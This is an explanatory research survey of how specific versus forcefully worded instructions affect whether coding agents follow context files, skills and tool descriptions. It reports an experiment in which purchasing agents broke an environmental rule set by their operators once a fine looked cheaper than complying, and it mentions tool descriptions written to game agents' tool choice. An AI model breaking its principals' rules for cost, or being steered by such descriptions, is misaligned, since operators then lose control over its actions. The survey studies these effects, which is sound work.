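# Specific versus forceful instructions to language-model agents

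## What specific and forceful instructions are, and how to separate their effects

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Agents write software, search the web and handle purchases, and people direct them mostly with instructions in ordinary language. When an agent does the wrong thing or skips something it should have done, the person who wrote the instructions can revise them in two obvious ways. They can make the request more specific by naming the exact tool, command or moment, or they can state the same request more forcefully, with capitals, "MUST", urgency or a threat.

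People often make an instruction more specific and more forceful in the same edit. When the agent's behaviour changes, they don't learn which change caused it. Anyone can add capitals, but naming the right action requires knowing what it is. The practical question is when naming the action works better than stressing it, and when neither is enough.

### What surrounds the model

Much of the research uses coding agents. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug. The model itself only produces text, so to open a file or run a test it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness run a named function or command with given parameters. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and prompts, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps "harness" for the loop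 that calls the model and puts the system prompt and tool descriptions under "scaffolding", whereas *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The wider sense suits a study of instructions better, because two harnesses can pass the same sentence to a model in different forms. Any measured rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness.

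Instructions reach the model by several routes. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a code repository, gives a coding agent standing instructions for that project. These files can be long. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 676 versions of them from 307 repositories and found a median of 638 words and a maximum above 16,000, so a single rule is usually one of many. Tool descriptions also carry instructions. According to Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, the common protocols show the model only a tool's name, its description and the format of its inputs, so whoever writes the description is also instructing the agent.

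A skill, which is a packaged set of instructions or documentation, works differently because the agent has to choose it first. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a directory containing a file called SKILL.md. According to the format's website, Agent Skills, the agent has only the skill's name and description at startup and reads the full text when a task matches that description. An instruction inside a skill therefore has no effect in a session where the agent never opens the skill, however well the instruction is worded.

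None of these routes forces the model to comply. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration. It recommends hooks for actions that must happen at a fixed point. Hooks are shell commands that the harness runs whatever the model decides.

### Specificity and intensity

Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, defines prompt specificity as how detailed or vague a prompt is. For agents that is slightly too loose, since a prompt can give pages of detail about a project's history and leave the action open. A better handle comes from *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), whose user study had people compare pairs of instructions by asking how many conditions a response must meet to be fully correct, and whether one instruction amounted to the other plus extra constraints. Applied to agents, specificity is how narrowly an instruction fixes what to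 do. It has at least four parts:

- the tool or action ("run `npm test`", where a vaguer writer would put "test")
- the triggering condition ("before committing")
- the value ("2-space indentation", where a vaguer writer would put "format code properly")
- the order of steps ("read the progress notes, then the test results, then the code")

An instruction can be specific in one part and open-ended in another. For example, "Always use the search tool when it would help" specifies exactly which tool to use but leaves the decision of when to use it almost entirely to the agent.

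Intensity is how strongly an instruction is worded, independent of its content. It comes from modal verbs ("should", "must"), capitals, repetition, urgency, threats and claims of priority ("this rule overrides all others"). Researchers can treat intensity as a scale. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that range from neutral to forceful while the image and the correct answer stay the same. The models it tests answer questions about pictures and do not act as agents, but the same design can be used for agents. Changing intensity alone is hard, however. The study's strongest prompts push the model to answer when it might have abstained, which is arguably a new request.

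### One instruction in four versions

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation includes the instruction "Test your changes" and a more specific version, "Run `npm test` before committing", where `npm test` is the command that runs a JavaScript project's tests. Adding "CRITICAL: You MUST" to each makes four versions in total. The compliance rates in the table are invented, only to show the arithmetic.

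| | Plain | Forceful |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague** | "Test your changes." (20%) | "CRITICAL: You MUST test your changes." (30%) |
| **Specific** | "Run `npm test` before committing." (80%) | "CRITICAL: You MUST run `npm test` before committing." (85%) |

An experimenter would fill such a table with real numbers by putting one version at a time in the same place in the same context file and running the same tasks with the same model and harness. They would repeat each task several times because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. The score for each of the four versions is the share of sessions in which the agent ran `npm test` before committing its changes.

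The effect of specificity is the average gain from the vague row to the specific row. This gain is 80 − 20 = 60 points with plain wording and 85 − 30 = 55 with forceful wording, for an average of 57.5. The effect of intensity is the average gain from the plain column to the forceful column. This gain is 30 − 20 = 10 points when the instruction is vague and 85 − 80 = 5 when it is specific, for an average of 7.5. The interaction is the intensity gain for specific instructions minus the gain for vague ones, 5 − 10 = −5 points (some textbooks halve it). A negative value means that force adds less when the instruction names the action.

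Suppose a developer goes straight from the top-left cell to the bottom-right. Compliance rises by 65 points, and the capitals seem to have worked very well. The other two cells show that the specific wording alone would have raised it by 60 points. Real studies rarely fill in all four cells.

Some of the negative interaction could be a ceiling effect, since a rate of 80% has less room to rise than a rate of 20%. Comparing odds (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance) partly corrects for this. Forceful wording multiplies the odds by about 1.7 in the vague row and about 1.4 in the specific row, so the interaction is negative on both scales in this invented example, though it might not be in real data.

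Sample size is a more common problem. With 50 independent sessions per version, the average intensity effect of 7.5 points would have a standard error of about 5.7 points, too large to distinguish the effect from zero with confidence. The specificity effect would still be obvious. With 500 sessions per version, the intensity effect would also be clear, but the interaction would not. A small study that finds no effect of capitals may therefore have missed a real one.

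The same approach extends to more factors. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) combines two alternative system instructions with four prompt features that can each be turned on or off, and tests all 32 combinations on the same set of questions.

### What else changes with the wording

The hardest confound to remove is information. "Run `npm test`" gives the agent the project's test command. An agent told only to test its changes may have to find that command, and if it runs a single test file some other way, it has followed the instruction but still scores zero. Part of the invented 57.5 points would come from knowledge and part from direction. An experimenter can reduce this confound by listing the test command in the project's README under all four versions, but cannot eliminate it, because a specific instruction consists partly of the information it adds.

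Specific instructions also tend to be longer, and rewording an instruction can move its important words. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) measured both effects across nine models, using instructions that required an exact count. A longer affirmative version lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the target later in the instruction lowered it by 18.2 points.

The surrounding file seems to matter less. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the agent had to put the comment `// @tracked` at the start of every function it wrote or changed. He varied the file from 25 to 500 lines and moved the rule from top to bottom, and neither change made a detectable difference to compliance. The size result is in tension with Anthropic's advice to keep such files under 200 lines because longer ones reduce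 adherence. McMillan's evidence against a size effect is fairly strong for his simple rule, but for position he only failed to find an effect. The task did matter. Compliance differed by 26.2 points between two of his coding tasks under the same kind of rule, so differences between wordings tested on different tasks may come from the tasks.

Forceful wording can also change the content of an instruction. "Do whatever it takes to make the tests pass" conveys urgency but also permits any method. Saying in a tool's description that it "should be called whenever possible" adds a priority that the plain description lacked. Threats can add facts that affect compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models acting as purchasing agents an environmental rule and a list of vendors on which the certified ones cost nearly twice as much. When the rule was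 a plain command with no penalty, ten of the twelve always chose a certified vendor. When another version added that a fine of 2,400 dollars was possible and that being caught was unlikely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. The cheapest certified vendor cost exactly 2,400 dollars more than the cheapest uncertified one, so the warning supplied a financial case for breaking the rule.

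The same experiment compares the command with a neutral statement of fact. The printed versions differ slightly in content, although Okamoto and colleagues describe it as constant. The command requires certified vendors, while the neutral sentence reports only that the state has enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases. Under the neutral sentence, Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 40% and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. It is hard to know how much of Gemini's drop came from the softer tone and how much from the missing requirement. A third version states that the rule is not mandatory, which changes the rule itself.

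Shortening a prompt sometimes removes several things at once. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compares a long, emphatic system prompt from Google's Antigravity agent with a one-paragraph summary of its design advice, which drops the length, the emphasis and all the prompt's other content. If the two versions perform alike, that is decent evidence that the extras were unnecessary, but if they differ, we can't tell which extra was responsible.

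A single sentence also can't reliably represent a whole style. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, wrote one rule about a marker comment in four ways and tested each on 86 tasks with four pairings of harness and model. With Claude Sonnet 5, compliance was 71.6% for a direct command and 17.3% for a version beginning with "Never". With Claude Opus 5, the same two sentences got 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that "Never" backfires on Sonnet, because the study tested only one "Never" sentence, which also turned a request into a ban. Tsuchida and colleagues warn that a gap may come from the particular sentence and not from the style.

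Finally, the same words can be delivered in different ways. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) keeps the text fixed and varies whether it arrives in the system message, a user message, a tool result or a memory note. Order alone can also have a large effect. When Faghih and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 two functionally identical tools with the same description, it correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so they ran every later comparison in both orders.

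### Compliance, success and overtriggering

The compliance rate is the share of cases in which the agent did what the instruction said. The success rate is the share of tasks it completed correctly. An agent told to run `npm test` can comply but commit its changes despite three failures, or it can fix the bug without ever running the tests. Voria and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that agents used tools named in a context file far more often than unnamed ones, but that the files changed task success only slightly.

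Success is usually visible in the final state of the files or the database, but compliance often shows only in the transcript, the full record of a run. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends checking intermediate steps, such as specific tool calls, which it says reveals at once whether a new prompt or model has broken a core behaviour. Voria and colleagues worked from finished commits, so they counted only instructions whose effects show up in files. "Run `npm test` before committing" would fall outside their study, however specific it is.

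Compliance rates also depend on whether a study scores individual functions or whole sessions. McMillan scored each function separately. Tsuchida and colleagues used nearly the same marker but counted a session as compliant only if every function carried it. An agent with a 95% chance of marking each function, independently of the others, would score about 95% by McMillan's method but only about 44% by Tsuchida and colleagues' method in longer sessions of 16 functions.

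Overtriggering is using a tool or applying a rule when it is not needed. A test made only of cases that need the tool cannot detect it, since an agent that calls the tool every time gets a perfect score. Anthropic's guide to evaluations therefore recommends including cases where the behaviour should not occur. Force is one possible cause of overtriggering, and a broad trigger is another. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" will cause overtriggering on Claude Opus 4.6, even though the phrase has no capitals beyond the first letter.

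An agent can overtrigger by following an instruction exactly. If it is told "Run `npm test` before committing", it may run the whole test suite after correcting one spelling mistake in a README. The natural fix is to add a narrower condition, such as "if you changed any code", but adding a condition may also reduce compliance. In the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues, rewriting the direct command as an if-sentence without changing its scope lowered Claude Opus 5's compliance from 78.0% to 64.2%. They suggest that the agent overlooks the rule more easily because it must first judge whether the condition applies.

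## Naming a tool or library in a coding agent's instruction file

The program uv installs Python packages and runs commands in a project's environment. A developer whose project depends on it can write "use uv" in AGENTS.md and hope that the agent stops using pip, the older installer. The main evidence on whether this works comes from a February 2026 study by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested whole context files, comparing agents that had one with agents that did not.

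The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They took 300 real issues from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark that covers 11 popular Python repositories without developer-written context files. They built another 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written context files, which averaged 641 words. Each agent attempted every task once with no context file and once with a file that a model had generated using the agent's recommended command. On the 138 new tasks, each agent made a third attempt with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests for that task.

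When a context file mentioned uv, agents called it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Tools specific to one repository averaged 2.5 calls when mentioned and fewer than 0.05 when not. Gloaguen and colleagues infer that agents generally follow context files, so a failure to follow instructions can't explain why the files didn't raise task success.

These are average numbers of calls, not compliance rates. A mean of 1.6 could come from a dozen calls in each of a few sessions and none in the rest. A mention also doesn't have to be an instruction, since "this project uses uv" counts the same as "run every command through uv".

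### Whether the mention caused the calls

Agents would call uv more often in repositories whose context files mention it even if they ignored those files completely, so the ratio of more than 160 to 1 is not decisive evidence that the mention causes the use. Files mention uv mostly where the project uses it. Such a project usually contains a lock file called `uv.lock` and often a README with uv commands, and an agent can find both without a context file. In a project that installs its packages some other way, the developer has no reason to mention uv and the agent has no reason to run it.

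Differences between the two sets of tasks may add to the problem. For the 138 new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues provided uv in the containers (the isolated environments where the agents worked). For SWE-bench, they used the benchmark's original containers, which may not have had it. If the "not mentioned" group includes many SWE-bench runs, its agents may often have been unable to use uv.

The figures for pytest, the most common program for running Python tests, look suspicious for a similar reason. Agents ran it almost exclusively when a file mentioned it. The mention alone is unlikely to explain this, because coding models hardly need to be told that pytest exists. Part of the reason is probably that Django, which supplies more SWE-bench tasks than any other repository, runs its tests with its own script rather than pytest.

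A better comparison runs the same tasks with and without the file. Gloaguen and colleagues also did this, and found that agents used uv and repository-specific tools more when the file was present. The agents also ran more tests, and searched, read and wrote more files. The repository and container were the same in both conditions, so this is decent evidence that the files caused some of the extra calls. The researchers did not calculate a ratio for this comparison, and the figure of 160 to 1 is not a substitute for one.

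Removing a file also removes several hundred words, of which two or three may be the tool's name. If a project runs its tests with `uv run pytest` and the agent would have discovered this by itself, a file containing only "test thoroughly" would still increase uv calls, because the agent would run more tests, each through uv.

The study comes closest to isolating the effect of tool names in an experiment on sections of the generated files. The researchers had GPT-5.4 delete the tooling section, which covered setup and tool choice, and then ran GPT-5.2 on both sets of tasks again. On SWE-bench, the average cost per task fell from about 33 cents to 27, while the success rate barely changed. On the new tasks, neither changed significantly. The lower cost suggests that the section had been affecting what the agent did, but the researchers report no tool counts for these runs. Counting uv calls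 would have been a more direct test, and it would be better still to delete only the sentence about uv from a developer's file.

Naming a project's tools in a context file probably makes an agent use them more, though how much more is unknown. Gloaguen and colleagues did not vary how forcefully the instructions were worded, so their study provides no evidence about the effect of forceful wording.

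### Why success barely changed

The table gives averages over the four pairings of agent and model, worked out from the results that Gloaguen and colleagues published.

| Tasks | Context file | Success rate | Cost compared with no file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 48.8% | |
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | 48.3% | +20% |
| New tasks | None | 59.6% | |
| New tasks | Generated | 57.8% | +23% |
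| New tasks | Developers' own | 62.0% | about +19% |

No difference in success between having a file and having none was statistically significant. The study's headline figure of over 20% extra cost fits the generated files. The developers' files added slightly less on average, but the increase ranged from about 6% with GPT-5.1 mini to about 42% with GPT-5.2.

An earlier version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* reported a 4% gain from developers' files, which a commenter in mustaphah's Hacker News thread on the paper called massive for a simple markdown file. The revised gain is 2.4 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Working backwards from that p-value, the data fit anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6, so the benefit could still be large enough to matter, or there may be none.

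Success is a limited measure of whether naming a tool helps, though, because the tests check whether the code works, not whether the agent installed its packages with uv or pip. A developer may still want uv for other reasons, such as keeping the lock file up to date.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an average showing no effect can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. This may have happened on the new tasks, where, with developers' files, Qwen3-30B-Coder rose from 45.7% to 53.6% and Sonnet 4.5 fell from 73.2% to 70.3%. But each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so noise could explain both changes.

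Much of what the files contained was also available elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the repositories' other documentation and tested three of the four pairings, leaving out Claude Code to save money. Generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A context file adds little by repeating a command that is already in the README. The researchers therefore advise developers to include only what the agent needs and can't find in the README, such as an unusual convention.

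Detail that doesn't tell the agent to do anything seems to have helped least. Eight of the twelve developer-written files included an overview of the codebase, as did nearly all the generated files except those by GPT-5.1 mini. Yet the files did not meaningfully shorten the time before an agent first touched a file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, when the text was already in its context.

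### A smaller study and a slow test suite

In July 2026 *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, by the independent researcher Khatri, reported a smaller experiment with newer models. Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on the same 15 plus two more, three times per task under each of three conditions. The agent either had no context, had the whole AGENTS.md always in its prompt, or got a hint to consult a small wiki in the repository, which it could open when it chose.

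| | No context | File always in the prompt | Wiki on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| **Codex** | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These success rates agree with the finding of Gloaguen and colleagues but add little evidence for it. Khatri estimated by simulation that a study of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The two studies also overlap, because Khatri drew candidate repositories from the earlier study's list and both used opshin, a compiler for a specialised language.

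Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests, where one extra fact might have made the difference. One task required refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built the feature correctly except for a bug. He judged that no fact in a context file would have fixed these. He then reran two of the near-misses under every condition with both agents, and adding the file never turned consistent failure into a pass. If this pattern is typical, naming the right tool can't raise success much, because the agent struggles with designing the code.

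Khatri's most relevant result is that Claude ran the full test suite less often when its prompt included the opshin file, which warns that the suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the wiki. With either the file or the wiki, the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. The warning gives a specific running time and, as Khatri describes it, contains no threat. An agent that knows the suite is slow has a reason to run only the tests it needs.

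This result calls for caution because Khatri found it after the fact, on one repository and with one agent. Only three of the four tasks in the paired comparison moved in the expected direction, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). He removed the entire file, so some other line may have been responsible. He also calls the effect dose-dependent because the count falls steadily across the three conditions, but the opshin wiki had a larger effect than the AGENTS.md even though it was, if anything, the smaller dose. The two contained the same text, and the agent saw the wiki's copy only if it opened the wiki.

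Even so, the opshin result suggests why studies disagree about cost. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) found savings where Gloaguen and colleagues found extra expense. With an AGENTS.md file present, their agents produced about 20% fewer output tokens and finished about 20% sooner on average. Khatri attributes the disagreement partly to the agents, but mistakenly says that Gloaguen and colleagues studied only Claude models, when three of their four pairings used other models.

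He also attributes the savings to the mechanics of larger prompts, but larger prompts should raise token use. The instructions in the files are a more likely explanation. An instruction to run every test before finishing makes the agent do more work, while the right command or a warning about a slow suite can save it some. Nobody has tested this directly by sorting the files by the instructions they contain.

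### `unittest.mock` and "mock objects"

All these studies compare files. In *Instruction Best Practices*, the practitioner Gábor Mészáros compared individual sentences, which is much closer to the question. His examples concern mocks, which replace real components, such as a payment service, in tests. One version of the rule described the category ("Avoid using mock objects in tests") and the other named the Python standard library's module for making mocks ("Do not use unittest.mock"). He reports that agents followed the named version roughly ten times more often, in over a thousand trials per finding, with the same model, context and position in the file.

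That last figure is almost certainly a misdescription. In a later article, *The State of AI Instruction Quality*, Mészáros gives the effect as an odds ratio of 10.9 from 1,000 runs. An odds ratio of ten is not the same as ten times the compliance. A further post, *Do NOT Think of a Pink Elephant*, puts the advantage of precise naming at 28 percentage points. If both figures describe the same test, only two pairs of compliance rates fit them:

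- about 4% for the category and 32% for the name, which makes the named rule nearly eight times as likely to be followed
- about 68% for the category and 96% for the name, which makes it 1.4 times as likely

If the first possibility is right, agents still break the named rule in two sessions out of three, and the developer needs something stronger than a sentence in the instruction file. If the second is right, naming the module nearly solves the problem. Mészáros does not publish the rates, so we can't tell which it is.

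He also does not name the model or the agent, describe the coding task, or say how many different tasks he used. His numbers are consistent with one another. With 500 runs for each wording, a 28-point gap would give a p-value of around 10⁻³⁰, which is about what he reports. But a p-value that small only rules out chance variation between runs. A thousand runs of one task with one model would give the same p-value without showing whether the result holds for other tasks or models.

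Mészáros's published dataset can't settle this, because it describes the text of instruction files and not what agents did with them. It covers 28,721 repositories and 3.3 million instructions, about two-thirds of which name no specific tool, file or command. A heading in his article gives 90%, but that is the share of configurations with at least one such instruction. In a comment, he mentions an "experiments repo" with data on a different result. He also develops Reporails, a program that checks instruction files for faults, including the failure to name something specific, so he has an interest in the effect being large.

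Besides naming the library, the second rule changes "avoid" to the firmer "do not", so the comparison varies intensity slightly as well as specificity. The named rule also forbids less, which makes it easier to follow. An agent that writes its own fake payment class by hand, or uses another mocking library, has obeyed "Do not use unittest.mock" but broken "Avoid using mock objects". If Mészáros scored each rule by its own terms, part of the gain came from this narrower scope. If he only checked whether `unittest.mock` appeared in the code, the comparison is fairer, but it misses the other kinds of mock that a developer presumably wanted to prevent. His rewritten example in the later post also bans `pytest.monkeypatch`, which shows how a ban on one name can grow into a list.

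### Broad and wrong conditions

Mészáros also kept "do not use unittest.mock" fixed and varied the condition in front of it. From best to worst compliance, his four versions were:

1. "When writing tests for src/payments/"
2. "When writing tests"
3. "When working with databases"
4. "When working with external services"

The second did nearly as well as the first, and he reports a 74-point gap between exact and broad conditions. Surprisingly, at the low end, agents left out `unittest.mock` more often under the condition about databases, which is irrelevant to a test of payment code, than under the one about external services, which does apply. He advises developers to name an exact path or drop the condition.

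It is odd to call the third result compliance, however, because a rule about databases does not cover a payments test. An agent that uses a mock there has not broken the rule, and one that avoids mocks because of the rule is overtriggering. The ranking therefore measures how often `unittest.mock` was absent, and an agent that interpreted conditions perfectly would score badly on the third version.

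The phrase "external services" may also have done poorly for an ordinary reason. Programmers use mocks largely to avoid calling external services during tests, so the phrase brings up exactly the situation in which mocking is normal. An agent could also reason that a test with a fake payment service doesn't involve an external service at all. Either would lower compliance with this phrase without showing that broad conditions are bad in general. The second version, "When writing tests", is very broad and did almost as well as the exact path. Unlike the fourth version, it has a condition that an agent can easily check. That fits the suggestion by Tsuchida and colleagues that agents overlook conditional rules because they must first judge whether the condition applies.

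### Whether the name itself matters

Mészáros explains both results differently. He argues that a model about to write a mock would produce the text `unittest.mock`, so a rule containing that text matches what the model is about to generate, and that "mock objects" has less effect because it matches many things loosely. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but his experiments measure only what agents did, not whether this matching happens inside the model.

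His later post complicates the simple form of this hypothesis by arguing that a ban puts the forbidden idea into the model's context and makes it more likely, as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) raises the same possibility for instructions such as "do not mention X", which require the model to represent X to avoid it. If so, the exact text of the forbidden import should be the worst thing to put in a rule, whereas the matching account predicts that it is the best. Both effects could exist, with the benefit of matching usually larger, but that theory would fit a result in either direction unless someone measures the two effects separately.

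Mészáros recommends putting the desired action first. In his test, with 500 runs per condition, agents broke the rule 31% of the time when it opened with the ban and 7% when it opened with "Use real service clients from tests/fixtures/". He describes the two versions as the same words in a different order, but his printed examples also give different reasons for the rule. The reason in the ban-first version is that "mocked tests" had passed while the real integration was broken, while the other version gives only the benefits of real tests. He reports that mentioning the forbidden thing in the reason doubles violations, so some of the 24-point gap may come from that sentence rather than the order.

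A fairly easy experiment could separate the effect of naming a tool from the effect of being precise. One group of agents would get "Do not use `unittest.mock`", and another "Do not use the mocking module in Python's standard library". Both instructions forbid exactly the same thing, and any capable coding model can identify the module from the second. The first group should do much better if matching text matters most, but the two should do about equally well if agents mainly need to know exactly what the rule covers. A third group could get "Do not use mock objects", with every run scored for use of that module and for use of mocks of any kind.

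## Telling an agent to consult its documentation

A coding model already knows what `unittest.mock` is, so it only has to notice and obey a rule against using it. An agent told to consult documentation also has to fetch the text and apply it to the task. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from January 2026, measured both steps. Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework for building websites. Version 16 introduced functions that were missing from current models' training data, so an agent that didn't look them up tended to write wrong or outdated code.

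Vercel packaged the documentation as a skill and compared four set-ups. In the table, "build" means the code compiled, and "lint" means it passed automatic checks for style and common errors.

| Set-up | Overall pass rate | Build | Lint | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill available | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill plus an instruction to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
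| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the skill was merely available, the agent did not load it in 56% of cases, and the pass rate stayed at the baseline. Vercel then added a sentence to AGENTS.md telling the agent to "first explore the project structure, then invoke the nextjs-doc skill for documentation" before writing code. With that instruction, the agent loaded the skill in over 95% of cases, and the pass rate rose by 26 percentage points.

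It is a little odd that the skill had no effect before that. If the agent loaded it in 44% of cases, one would expect a bit under half of the later gain, or about 12 points. Perhaps the agent loaded it for tasks it could already do, or too late to help. The missing 12 points could also be noise, because the test seems to have been small.

Vercel does not report how many tasks it used, how many times it ran them or which model it tested. But every percentage in the table fits a set of 19 tasks, with 10, 10, 15 and 19 passes overall. If that is right, five more tasks passed with the instruction. Even if no task got worse, a paired test gives p = 0.06. With the index, nine more tasks passed than in the baseline (p = 0.004), which is much harder to attribute to chance. Vercel says it used retries to rule out variation between runs, but doesn't say how it combined the results. It was also testing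 its own framework and offers a command that installs the index. However, it had expected skills to do better, and it runs a public directory of them.

### What the index changed

The index was an 8-kilobyte list of the documentation files in a local folder. Vercel mainly attributes its success to the agent no longer having to decide whether to look something up. That is only partly true, because the index gave the files' locations, not their text, and the agent still had to choose to open them. But the agent could see a full list of topics from the start, whereas the skill had offered only a name and a short description.

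The index also came with a line beginning "IMPORTANT: Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning". Vercel calls this a key instruction but reports no result without it. The 79% and 100% setups therefore differed in where the information was, how much of it was visible at the start, and the instruction about using it.

Vercel's 47-point gain seems hard to reconcile with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that context files had a negligible effect on success. The most likely reason for the difference is that Vercel deliberately chose tasks that required facts the model lacked.

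### "You MUST invoke" and "explore first"

Vercel also compared two ways of telling the agent to use the skill. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, modelled its code on the patterns there and missed the project's own context. It did better when told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill. One task involved `use cache`, a directive that makes Next.js store a result for reuse, and required changes to both a page and the project's configuration file. The agent changed both when told to explore first, but with the "MUST" wording it wrote the page correctly and left the configuration file unchanged.

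The forceful wording may have done worse for reasons other than its force, because the two instructions also differ in content. Both name the skill, but the second drops the capitals and "MUST" and adds a step, looking through the project before reading the skill. An agent that has just looked through a project is more likely to know that it has a configuration file, whatever the tone of the request.

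Testing two more instructions, "Invoke the skill" and "You MUST explore the project first, then invoke the skill", would separate the causes. If the agent also missed the configuration file with the first but not with the second, the exploration step would be responsible. That seems the likelier result, though an emphatic demand for one step could conceivably make an agent neglect the others.

The evidence is also limited. Vercel describes only one task and gives no pass rate for the "MUST" wording. It reports the comparison before explaining that it rewrote its original tests because they had ambiguous prompts and sometimes checked how the code was written instead of what it did. The example does show that an agent can fully follow an instruction to read the documentation and still fail the task.

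### When agents follow the documentation too closely

The website-building company Wix saw something similar in *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*. Agents built extensions with Wix's command-line tools or wrote scripts for its programming interface, using the ordinary documentation, an improved version, or skills. Wix ran each task three times per condition. It did not vary how forcefully the agents were told to read the material.

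| | Improved documentation | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Command-line tasks completed** | 85% | 78% |
| **Programming-interface tasks completed** | 80% | 80% |

One skill told agents to build a widget with a popular library based on React, although the project's starting files used Wix's own system. The agent built the React version, found that it didn't fit the project and started again, using 94% more tokens than with the improved documentation. As at Vercel, the agent followed the guide at the expense of the project. Some agents without skills found simpler solutions, so Wix concludes that skills can make agents "less curious". Accurate skills, by contrast, cut token use by 30–50% on some tasks.

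Precise corrections to the documentation, such as a missing method call or an installation step that agents kept overlooking, raised completion on the command-line tasks from 67% to 87%. This is decent evidence that exact content helps, but Wix wrote the corrections after studying the agents' failures and apparently tested them on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. The agents also judged their own completion. The 7-point gap between documentation and skills represents only a few runs, since the 250 runs were spread over three conditions and two kinds of task.

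### Trials of skill activation

Several developers have measured only the first step, whether the agent loads a skill. In *How to Make Claude Code Skills Activate Reliably*, Spence compared two instructions, using hooks to add them to requests. He ran five prompts about the web framework SvelteKit ten times each on Claude Haiku 4.5. The simple instruction told the model to use a skill if the prompt matched the skill's keywords. The longer one, headed "MANDATORY SKILL ACTIVATION SEQUENCE", required the model to write YES or NO for every skill, load each skill marked YES, and only then start work. It also described the evaluation as "WORTHLESS" unless the model went on to load those skills.

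Spence reports success rates of 20% for the simple instruction and 84% for the long one. However, his results for the five prompts average 40% for the simple instruction, which is still far below 84%. He attributes the difference mainly to having the model write YES or NO, which he thinks commits it to acting, and says the aggressive language also helps. He didn't test the same steps in calm language, so we can't tell from his trial whether the aggressive language made a difference.

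His later test, *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*, comes closer to separating the two. It used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and ran 22 prompts twice on each version.

| Instruction added to the request | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| One plain line | 13 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Forceful steps | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Names of the matching skills | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
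| Similar steps through another kind of hook | 12 of 22 | 9 of 22 |

In the fourth version, a small model first picked the relevant skills, and the hook then told Claude to activate them. Naming the skills worked as well as the long, forceful procedure and was faster, but it depends on the small model picking the right ones. On five further prompts that needed no skill, the small model wrongly recommended one four times, while Claude loaded no unnecessary skills with the forceful procedure. That procedure has the agent write YES or NO for each skill, which lets it reject the ones it doesn't need. This probably explains why such emphatic wording didn't make it load skills unnecessarily.

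The last row suggests that forceful wording is not enough by itself, since similar text had no effect when the model received it by another route. Spence guesses that the model gives that route less weight. The forceful version is also flawed because its worked example names two of the four skills under test as correct choices. Spence stopped each run after 20 seconds, so the test did not measure whether the skills improved the code.

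Codeminer42's *Your AI Skills Setup Is Probably Wrong* tested Vercel's better wording in longer conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, but with "the relevant skill" in place of the skill's name. The agent loaded a skill on 5 of 15 turns, compared with 1 of 15 without any instruction. It loaded one on 10 of 15 turns with a plugin called Superpowers, which opens each session with text such as "YOU DO NOT HAVE A CHOICE. YOU MUST USE IT".

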